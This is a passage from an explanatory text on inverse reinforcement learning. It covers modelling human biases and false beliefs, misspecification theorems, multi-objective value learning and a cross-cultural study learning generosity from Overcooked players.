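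It works less well where judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice in a pair of gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. If the woman at the café has sworn off coffee, some of her friends will say she wants it, and others will say she has a habit she wants to break. Whoever builds the machine has to decide which friends' judgement it should use and how much weight to give her own account.

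## Allowing for human mistakes and false beliefs

A commuter takes the scenic road to work on 73% of days. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with a sensitivity of 1 would conclude that the scenic road is worth 1 unit more to her than the fast one. But suppose she actually prefers the fast road, also by 1 unit, and avoids it because she wrongly believes that roadworks close it on two days out of three. If she met a barrier and had to turn round, she would end up 2 units worse off than if she had taken the scenic road. By her own reckoning, then, the fast road is worth

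$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-2) = -1$$

compared with the scenic one, and so she takes the scenic road on 73% of days.

A learner that is given the fact that the fast road is open, and models her as having this information too, attributes the whole −1 to a dislike of that road. It infers a preference of the right size but in the wrong direction, and more data only increases its confidence in this result. A navigation app that relied on this learner would keep sending her along the scenic road, when she only needs to be told that the fast road is open.

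A learner that accounts for her belief can avoid the error. Let $p$ be the chance she gives to the fast road being closed, and $x$ the advantage of that road when it is open. Her choices imply that $(1-p)x - 2p = -1$. Setting $p = 2/3$ gives $x = 1$, which is her real preference.

*Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, separates false beliefs like hers from bad planning. Someone with a false belief may plan well from the wrong facts, while someone who plans badly may know all the facts and still choose wrongly, for example by avoiding a risk that would be worth taking by their own standards. The learner can also lack information. In one example, a person walks to one corner to fetch a key and then to another to open a chest. A maximum-entropy learner whose data didn't record who had the key inferred that there was some reward along the way.

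### Doughnuts and a vegetarian café

People typically choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but some of the same people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A constant discount factor $\gamma$ can't produce this reversal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, $100 today counts for 100 and $110 tomorrow for 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums count for 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the larger one.

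Their simulated people choose with Boltzmann probabilities, based on the expected utility

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbf{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

*Naive* and *sophisticated* planners differ in how they predict their own next action, $a'$. A naive planner expects to keep weighing the options as they do now, with the delay at $d+1$. A sophisticated planner knows that when the time comes, the delay will restart from zero and whatever is close will look more attractive.

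Evans and colleagues ran these planners on a small map with a vegetarian café, two branches of a doughnut shop and a noodle shop. Suppose Alice values the vegetarian meal at 8 and a doughnut at 4, and the doughnut is three steps away and the meal six. At the start, the meal is worth 8/7 ≈ 1.14 to her and the doughnut 4/4 = 1, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal 8/4 = 2, so she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

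The learner runs this model backwards. It starts with a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting, randomness and type of planner, and works out how probable each combination makes the observed route. From Alice's route it infers that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop has closed, another explanation for Beth's detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know it had closed.

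People explained the routes in similar ways. When 120 participants had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the diner had accurate information, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Other people, without this background, wrote their own explanations and mostly mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

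In the most interesting test, a diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking the same detour as Beth. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The new model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. With so few participants, 54% is hardly distinguishable from an even split, so the result mainly shows that people don't simply count visits. Human judgments are also a doubtful standard because people could make the same errors as the model, and Evans and colleagues made finding an alternative a priority. Their model also counts eating the doughnuts as a lapse, although it is debatable whether a temptation is a mistake or a motive.

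### When a bias gives the reward away

It seems obvious that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found otherwise. They began with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

Changing one part of the Bellman update at a time models different biases. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average makes the modelled person erratic. Raising the probabilities $P$ of good outcomes makes them optimistic, magnifying negative rewards makes them loss-averse, and lowering $\gamma$ makes them short-sighted.

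Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight such biases in random tasks with ten states and 64 possible rewards, and gave the learner the correct model of each person. For every bias except the one about gains and losses, 30 steps of biased behaviour identified the reward better than 30 steps of rational behaviour at some strength of the bias.

In a driving simulation, a learner inferred more about a driver's reward when the driver planned less far ahead. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in the weight placed on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward they had, so on average the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The learner then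 gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted walker goes to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner assumes the walker considered both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

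A rough model of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It did so even when it confused one kind of short-sightedness with another. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, a learner needs a precise model of the bias, and nobody has one for real people. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because with real people they would have had no true reward to check against, since what people report about their own preferences may also be biased.

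### Learning the bias from data

A hand-built model can also assume the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could start again.

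Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias along with the reward. They needed assumptions, because any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They admit this is a strong assumption, because people have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. They then tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

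If the rewards of some tasks are known, the algorithm can use those tasks to train a neural network to learn how the person turns a reward into a policy. It then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the person did. If no rewards are known, the algorithm assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

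The test used 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids by simulated people with various biases. Half of these simulated people also had random noise in their choices. The figures below show the reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The learner used a neural network as its planner in the first four columns of figures and an exact planning calculation in the last.

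| Person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, assume near-optimal | Assume optimal, exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

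Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the neural network planned poorly. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score by about 10 points, and they judged that the loss from the network's poor planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. That is true for people who chose without noise, but with noise the exact planner often failed badly, so its average was well below that of either learning method. The starting assumption mattered even more, as the second algorithm averaged 2.6% without the initial training on an optimal planner.

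### People who are still finding out what they like

All the models so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but the commuter should eventually stop believing in the roadworks, because she tries the fast road on 27% of days and finds it open every time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose choices improve with experience, such as a viewer who samples several genres of film before discovering a love of thrillers. A recommendation system that averaged over the viewer's whole history would wrongly treat the early sampling as a preference for those genres.

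They first assume only that the viewer has *no regret*, meaning that the average shortfall per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. It is then enough to treat the viewer's latest choice as the best one. If the viewer's total shortfall after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the total shortfall from following this rule is at most $1 + f(T)$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, for instance, that is 101 units over 10,000 evenings. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other genres, because a viewer who has settled on thrillers may never show whether comedies come a close second or a distant last.

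The system can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge on their true tastes. It can then find the rewards that would produce the observed share of each genre, provided it knows the viewer's sensitivity and fixes the total of the rewards. Its average error shrinks as the early mistakes become a smaller part of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a learner could also match the viewer's eventual pattern of choice to within an error that grows only with the square root of time.

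Both results require that people learn. If the commuter were certain that the fast road was closed, she would never try it and never find out that it was open. Her shortfall would grow with every trip, and neither guarantee would apply.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Another approach uses only a limit on the size of people's mistakes, not a model of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator a number $\varepsilon$, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within that person's limit.

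Suppose two commuters want the same thing and choose between a fast road and a scenic road, whose values to them add up to 1. The first commuter takes the scenic road on 73% of days, and loses at most 0.1 on average compared with always taking the better road. If the fast road is better by $x$, this shortfall is $0.73x$, so $x$ is at most 0.14. If the scenic road is better, its advantage is at most 0.37. The second commuter takes the fast road on 90% of days with a shortfall of at most 0.05, which lowers the limit on the scenic road's advantage to 0.06. The learner can work out these limits even if neither commuter chooses optimally, and without knowing why they make mistakes.

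Kim and colleagues proved that each added demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly best behaviour, that behaviour is close to optimal under every remaining reward. This can be true even when no single demonstrator comes close to the best behaviour, as long as their mistakes are varied enough to rule out every badly wrong reward. In some cases where the method succeeds, maximum-entropy and ranking-based learners keep a fixed error no matter how good the data is.

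The learner can't tell from the example which road is better, and a reward that makes everything equally good always passes, so the learner needs another rule for choosing a reward. The guarantees also assume that nobody's shortfall exceeds the stated limit, but a commuter with a false belief could easily exceed it. If the fast road were really better by 0.3, the commuter who mostly takes the scenic road would have a shortfall of 0.22, and a limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. Setting the limit correctly requires some knowledge of the reward the learner is trying to find.

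### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Every usable model will therefore be wrong somewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. It defines success in two ways: finding a reward that has the same best policies as the true reward, and finding one that ranks all policies in the same order.

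| What the learner gets wrong | What it can still be sure of |
|---|---|
| The person's sensitivity, if it is the same in every state | The ranking of all policies |
| How the person's mistakes are distributed, if the best action is still the most common one in every state | The best policies |
| Assuming the person is always optimal when they aren't | Nothing |
| The discount factor | Nothing, unless actions never affect what happens next |
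| The transition probabilities | Nothing |

The second row shows that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about almost everything about a person's mistakes and still find the best policy, provided that the person takes every action occasionally and the best one most often. Random slips usually meet this condition, but systematic mistakes often don't. The commuter, for example, takes the worse road on 73% of days.

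The last two rows assume that the behavioural model predicts the same behaviour for any two rewards that rank all policies alike, as all the standard models do. They also require an exact match, so they don't show how much harm a tiny error in the discount factor can do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the harm can be great. It measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities differ at all from the ones the person plans with, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the person's true reward.

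The reason is the same as in the café example, where a reward that fit the commuter's behaviour under one discount factor could favour the other road if the factor were only 0.01 lower. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary by much more than that.

Such cases involve extreme rewards, and limiting the rewards a learner may choose could rule those cases out. For example, if only one step in the task carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. But the person's real reward must fall within the limits. Whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters is an open question.

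They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can have large effects under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. Someone with a sensitivity of 1 who prefers the scenic road by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of days, and someone who prefers the fast road by 0.01 takes the scenic one on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This is less serious than it sounds, because the distance ignores how strongly people feel, and either commuter would lose only 0.01 per trip if a machine chose the wrong road. Her false belief about the roadworks is more worrying, because it is a mismatch in the transition probabilities that reverses a substantial preference without any extreme rewards.

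### The price of a more realistic model

Adding the commuter's belief to the model fixes the error only if the learner knows what she believes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and machine-learning researchers both describe people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. The calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The commuter's 73% fits a preference for the scenic road by 1 unit if she thinks the fast road is always open. It fits indifference if she thinks the fast road is closed half the time, and a preference for the fast road by 2 units if she thinks it is closed on three days out of four. If she is certain that it is closed, the learner can't infer from her choices how much she would like it.

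The richer model replaces the simple model's precise but wrong answer with a range that includes the truth. A machine that acts on what it infers is usually better off with the range, because it can then avoid actions that would be bad under any likely explanation. But each kind of mistake the model allows widens the range, and a model that allowed every kind would rule out nothing. The experimental results support a compromise. Chan and colleagues found that roughly the right type of bias was often enough, and Shah and colleagues could learn a bias without known rewards only by starting from near-optimal behaviour. It therefore makes sense to add the few biases for which psychologists have independent evidence, and to look beyond past choices for evidence of how strong those biases are.

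In the commuter's case, the machine could tell her that the fast road is open. If she has been avoiding roadworks, she will now take it on 73% of days. If she likes the scenery, she will carry on as before. Ten more trips would typically favour the right explanation by about 100 to 1, provided she believes the machine.

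## Learning several values at once, for different people and cultures

Two people can take the same road for different reasons, one to save time and the other to save fuel. A learner that infers a single reward for each of them blends everything the person cares about into one number per step, so it may learn that both like the road without learning why. An alternative is to keep a separate score for each value. The reward then becomes a list, or vector,

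$$\mathbf{R}(s,a) = \big(R_1(s,a), \dots, R_m(s,a)\big),$$

with one component for each of $m$ values. Person $j$ has a weight for each value, and that person's own reward is the weighted sum

$$R_j(s,a) = w_{j1}R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_{jm}R_m(s,a).$$

A decision task with a reward of this kind is a *multi-objective* MDP. The weighted sum looks like the ones in the taxi study, where the components were features such as miles of motorway. Here each component stands for a value, and the learner has to find out what that value means in practice. Separating the values from their weights is useful because people in the same town might agree about which road wastes the most fuel but disagree about how much that matters.

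### Grounding and weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), a value such as sustainability is only a label until someone specifies what it means in a particular setting. This specification, called the *value grounding*, is a function that scores each option by how well it serves the value. A person's *value system* is the ranking of options produced by combining these scores according to how important each value is to that person.

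In their example, a traveller can drive through the city centre or take the motorway. Efficiency is measured by the time taken and sustainability by the fuel burned, both counted as negative numbers.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about saving fuel still takes the motorway, although the city route is faster, because the fuel saved makes up for the extra time. If the two weights add up to 1, the traveller takes the city route only when the efficiency weight is above about 0.73, so a single trip shows only whether the weight is above or below that value. The weights also depend on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours would multiply the efficiency scores by 60, so the same traveller would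 need an efficiency weight 60 times smaller.

The method learns the grounding first. For each value separately, experts look at pairs of recorded trips and judge how much better one serves the value than the other. The judgement is a number between 0 and 1,

$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}},$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the score of trip $\tau$. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but here $y$ measures the strength of a judgement and not the chance of a choice. The motorway beats the city route on sustainability by 0.8, which gives $y \approx 0.69$. A neural network then learns a reward for each step of a trip, so that the totals reproduce the judgements.

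Inferring the grounding from behaviour wouldn't be enough, because someone who always chooses the best option doesn't show how the others rank. A ranking wouldn't be enough either, because the weights trade one score against another, so the size of each score matters. A learner given only the ranking on sustainability, with the motorway first, might score the motorway −1.9 instead of −1.2. The ranking would be unchanged, but the motorway's total would fall to −6.1 and the traveller would seem to prefer the city.

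Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if a chain of comparisons links the trips, a network that fits the judgements perfectly recovers each trip's true score, apart from a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't change how any weighted sum of scores ranks the trips. If the score is a weighted sum of $p$ known features, $p + 1$ well-chosen trips are enough to determine it. Real people can't supply exact values of $y$, so the proposal is to have them rate each trip on a numerical scale and convert the ratings. This leaves open whether a 4 for comfort means as much as a 4 for sustainability.

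The second stage uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn each person's weights from that person's own choices, with the groundings held fixed. With three values, it estimates three weights per person instead of a whole reward function.

### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

One test simulated a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 possible states. The two values were professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving lives even at great risk). Evacuating people from an intense fire without knowing the state of the building scores well on proximity and badly on professionalism. The learner received 10,000 graded comparisons for each value. With the learned groundings, it ranked at least 98.7% of test pairs correctly for every combination of weights tried.

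It then had to recover the weights of six simulated firefighters, from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. Every learned weight was within 0.002 of the true one. The values didn't conflict very sharply, though. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average professionalism score by about 15% and lowered the proximity score by about 17%.

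The other test used part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (time). The groundings were simple functions of the recorded features, and the learner recovered them almost perfectly. It also reproduced the simulated drivers' choices exactly. But it didn't always find their weights:

| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Learned weights | Test pairs ranked correctly |
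|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about fuel, yet the learner gave fuel a weight of 0.15. Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. This is the identifiability problem in a new form, and it does no harm as long as faster roads also use less fuel. If the driver changed to an electric car, which uses little energy in slow traffic, a navigation system with the learned weights might choose a slower road to save energy the driver doesn't care about.

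These results show only that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true, because the demonstrators were programs that chose by weighted sums, exactly as the algorithm assumes. It was also given their complete policies instead of a sample of trips, and the graded comparisons contained no errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumptions are strong. They assume that everyone shares roughly the same grounding, that nobody wants less of any value, and that other motives, such as a person's own needs, only break ties. For example, the model doesn't fit a driver who takes the slow road because she is hungry and it passes a bakery.

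### Groups of people who share weights

Learning weights for each person separately takes a lot of data per person, while a single set for everyone would describe an average that may fit nobody. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for groups in between. Everyone shares one grounding, and each group has its own weights. The algorithm works as follows:

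1. Each person compares pairs of recorded runs, once for each value ("which was safer?") and once overall.
2. The learner puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's overall choices.
3. It adjusts the grounding to fit the answers about single values, and adjusts each group's weights to fit the members' overall choices. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It trains a policy for each group, asks people to compare new runs produced by those policies, and returns to step 2.

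More groups fit people better but are harder to tell apart. To balance the two, the learner minimises

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}.$$

Representativeness is the average share of people's overall comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree.

The tests again used simulated people. In a smaller version of the fire, 15 firefighters had five different sets of weights between them. The algorithm found four groups in eight runs out of ten and five groups in the other two, and it predicted 96.8% of overall comparisons. An existing method that was adapted for the test and doesn't look for groups predicted 92.2%. In a driving task that involved reaching a destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights between them. The algorithm described them with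 four to six groups and predicted 90.8% of comparisons. Its grounding for comfort was poor and agreed with about 75% of the agents' judgements.

Step 4 was essential. When a version learned only from a fixed set of recordings, the policies trained on its rewards were useless, even though it predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' overall comparisons, nearly as many as the full method. Maximising a reward takes an agent into situations that the recordings didn't cover, so a reward can rank past behaviour well and still be bad to maximise.

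### When no weights fit

Every method so far in this section combines values by adding them up. Suppose a family is choosing a house and cares about being near work and near the grandparents. One house is next to work and scores (1, 0). Another is next door to the grandparents and scores (0, 1). A third is between the two and scores (0.4, 0.4). If nearness to work has weight $w$ and nearness to the grandparents has weight $1 - w$, the houses score

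$$w, \qquad 1 - w, \qquad 0.4w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4.$$

Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5, so the middle house never has the highest weighted score. Choosing the option whose lowest score is highest does select it, because its lowest score is 0.4 and the others' is 0. Wanting to avoid a complete failure on either value is not irrational.

The middle house is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other house is better on one value without being worse on another. Maximising a weighted sum finds only the Pareto-optimal options on the convex, or outward-bulging, part of the boundary. The middle house lies in a dent between the other two, so this method misses it. If the house scored more than 0.5 on both values, some weighted sum would select it.

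A learner that assumes weighted sums would also misinterpret a family's choice of the middle house. Under Boltzmann rationality, it would always give that choice a probability below one in three, whatever the weights and sensitivity. If a thousand families all chose middle houses, it would have to infer that they chose almost at random. The tests with simulated firefighters couldn't reveal this weakness, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave every agent a policy from the convex part of the boundary.

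The problem is smaller when people can alternate between options. Someone who has dinner near work one night and with the grandparents the next averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both values. A weighted sum is then good enough, as long as only the long-run average matters. A family can't alternate between houses, and tossing a coin would still leave one value completely unmet.

More flexible rules have drawbacks too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues considered replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, but nobody could then read a person's priorities from it. They suggest keeping the weighted sum but letting its weights depend on context, so that a driver who usually prefers speed might give more weight to sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood. This would help with people whose priorities change from place to place, but it wouldn't explain the family's choice, which involves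 only one context.

### Is one number enough?

The house example is relevant to a dispute about whether an agent needs more than one reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to learn to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. On this view, skills and subgoals don't need their own rewards, because the agent develops them to maximise the one reward.

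Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). A scalar is a single number. They accepted that agents can learn by maximising reward but denied that one number can account for everything that people, animals and machines do. They pointed out that animals have several needs to satisfy, that weighted sums miss options like the middle house, and that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change. They also argued that a powerful machine maximising a single number would be dangerous, since it could sacrifice anything the number left out or undervalued.

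The house example is an objection to adding values up, but it doesn't rule out using a single number. The lowest-score rule also gives each house one number (0, 0 or 0.4), and a machine that maximised that number would choose the middle house. More generally, an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few standard consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the average of a single quantity.

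The reply becomes awkward when decisions are spread over time. Suppose a machine serves only work on Monday, scoring (1, 0), and only family on Tuesday, scoring (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the lowest total is 1. But if the machine's reward each day is that day's lowest score, it gets 0 on both days. To reward it correctly, the designer has to include the running totals in the state and give the reward at the end, which amounts to keeping track of the values separately.

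Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Silver and colleagues were mainly asking what could produce intelligence, whereas Vamplew and colleagues were also asking what would make a machine safe and useful to people. A single number can represent one person's trade-offs if they are fixed and known. When the machine serves many people, or doesn't yet know their trade-offs, keeping values separate has a practical advantage, because the machine can change the weights without relearning what fuel and time are. Neither format helps if somebody left out a value. A separate difficulty is that people may be unable to rank some options at all.

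### Leaving a value out

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that somebody has already listed the relevant values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined what happens when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the machine's reward includes only some of them. They found the conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, the machine must be able to increase the attributes in its reward by reducing the others, and the person's losses must eventually outweigh the gains.

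Suppose an app plans someone's 12 free hours a week. The person cares about exercise, study and friends, and their utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. Each extra hour on an activity adds less than the one before, and utility is very low if any activity gets almost no time. The app's reward counts only exercise and study.

| Exercise | Study | Friends | App's reward | Person's utility |
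|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the app helps, because the person was getting too little exercise and study. After the second row, every further gain in the app's reward makes the person worse off, and their utility can fall without limit as time with friends approaches zero. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a reward is complete. Leaving a value out can also be much worse than giving it a slightly wrong weight, because with even a small positive weight on friends, the app would still leave some time for them.

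Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One is to make the machine keep the attributes missing from the reward at their present levels, so that any gain on the others is a real gain. This requires the machine to recognise attributes that nobody told it about. The other is to let the person revise the reward regularly, before the machine has optimised it too far. For example, the person might add friends to the list after feeling lonely for a few weeks.

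The theorem doesn't mean that every incomplete reward leads to disaster. If the app can move only an hour a week, or if seeing friends doesn't compete with anything it plans, the omission may not matter.

### Generosity in a kitchen game

All the demonstrators in the tests with firefighters and drivers were simulated. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a value from real people in two cultural groups. They argue that a machine should pick up a community's values by observation, as a child does, instead of starting with one moral code for everyone. Two of them, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff, also ran the studies of children sharing fruit and stickers.

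The participants were 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks work on opposite sides of a kitchen. A cook makes a soup by putting three onions in a pot, then earns 10 points by serving it. The onions are close to the pot on the left side and far from it on the right. The cook on the left can help the other cook by putting an onion on a counter between the two sides, but this leaves less time to make soup. The participants thought they were playing with another person, but a program controlled the other cook.

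Each participant played three one-minute rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. When the program was on the right, it signalled for help each time it passed the counter empty-handed. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup served and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in that round. In the second round, the program helped half of the participants, chosen at random. In the third round, those it had helped shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first, and the others shared about as many as before. Generosity therefore depended on whether people had just received help as well as on their background.

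Oliveira and colleagues then applied maximum-entropy IRL to the first round. They extracted 2,958 short recordings, each of which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 ended with sharing. A neural network learned a reward from 18 numbers describing the game, including the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion. The researchers trained one reward function on each cultural group. For comparison, they also trained one on only the sharing recordings and one on only the selfish ones.

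The learned rewards were scaled so that an onion in the player's own pot was worth 1. The other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the reward learned from White participants. These numbers are easy to interpret, which is an advantage of learning a reward rather than just copying the players.

### Do the learned rewards transfer?

Oliveira and colleagues tested the rewards in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two and about the same number in one. For each kitchen, they divided the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking with it. This ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino participants in every kitchen. But no participants played in the new kitchens, so the test doesn't show whether people would behave as the rewards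 predict.

The last test, "Keep or Donate", replaced onions with money. One agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. At each step both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses, and occasionally both receive a salary. The first agent's income roughly covers its expenses, but the other earns about 0.25 units per step and loses 1.2, so it quickly runs out without help. At each step, the first agent decides whether to donate one unit. It gets a reward of 1 for having money itself, 0.27 or 0.08 for the other agent having money, and a penalty of 1 for running out.

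The agent with the Latino participants' number donated more often. This was almost inevitable, because the two agents differed only in how much reward they got when the other agent had money. The hard part of the transfer was recognising that money in the donation game plays the role that onions played in the earlier game, and the researchers did that by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as "I have the resource", although an onion in the pot is closer to a point about to be scored than to savings. They point out that the obvious next step is to have Latino and White people play the donation game. If their donations don't differ in the predicted way, the machine has learned the wrong thing about them.

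Existing evidence suggests this could easily happen. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study of the Maasai of East Africa, in which men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. A machine may therefore predict people's behaviour better from how they understand a game than from its payoffs.

### How much did culture explain?

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that a model using gender, age, race and political orientation explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Latino participants shared more than White participants on average, by 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, so a machine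 that guessed a person's generosity from their ethnicity would often be wrong.

About 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. Men shared more than women, and according to the published study's appendix, this effect was twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. On these figures, the gender imbalance could account for about a third of the raw gap between the groups. The cultural difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they trained the reward functions without balancing the groups by gender, so the figures 0.27 and 0.08 probably reflect gender as well as culture.

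The study also covers only one kind of generosity, and only points were at stake, since participants received the same pay however many soups they served. A player might have shared an onion out of kindness, a sense of fairness or a wish to stop the calls for help, and the reward function doesn't distinguish between these motives. The study shows that IRL can detect a difference between groups of real people, but it is much weaker evidence that IRL can learn a culture's values.

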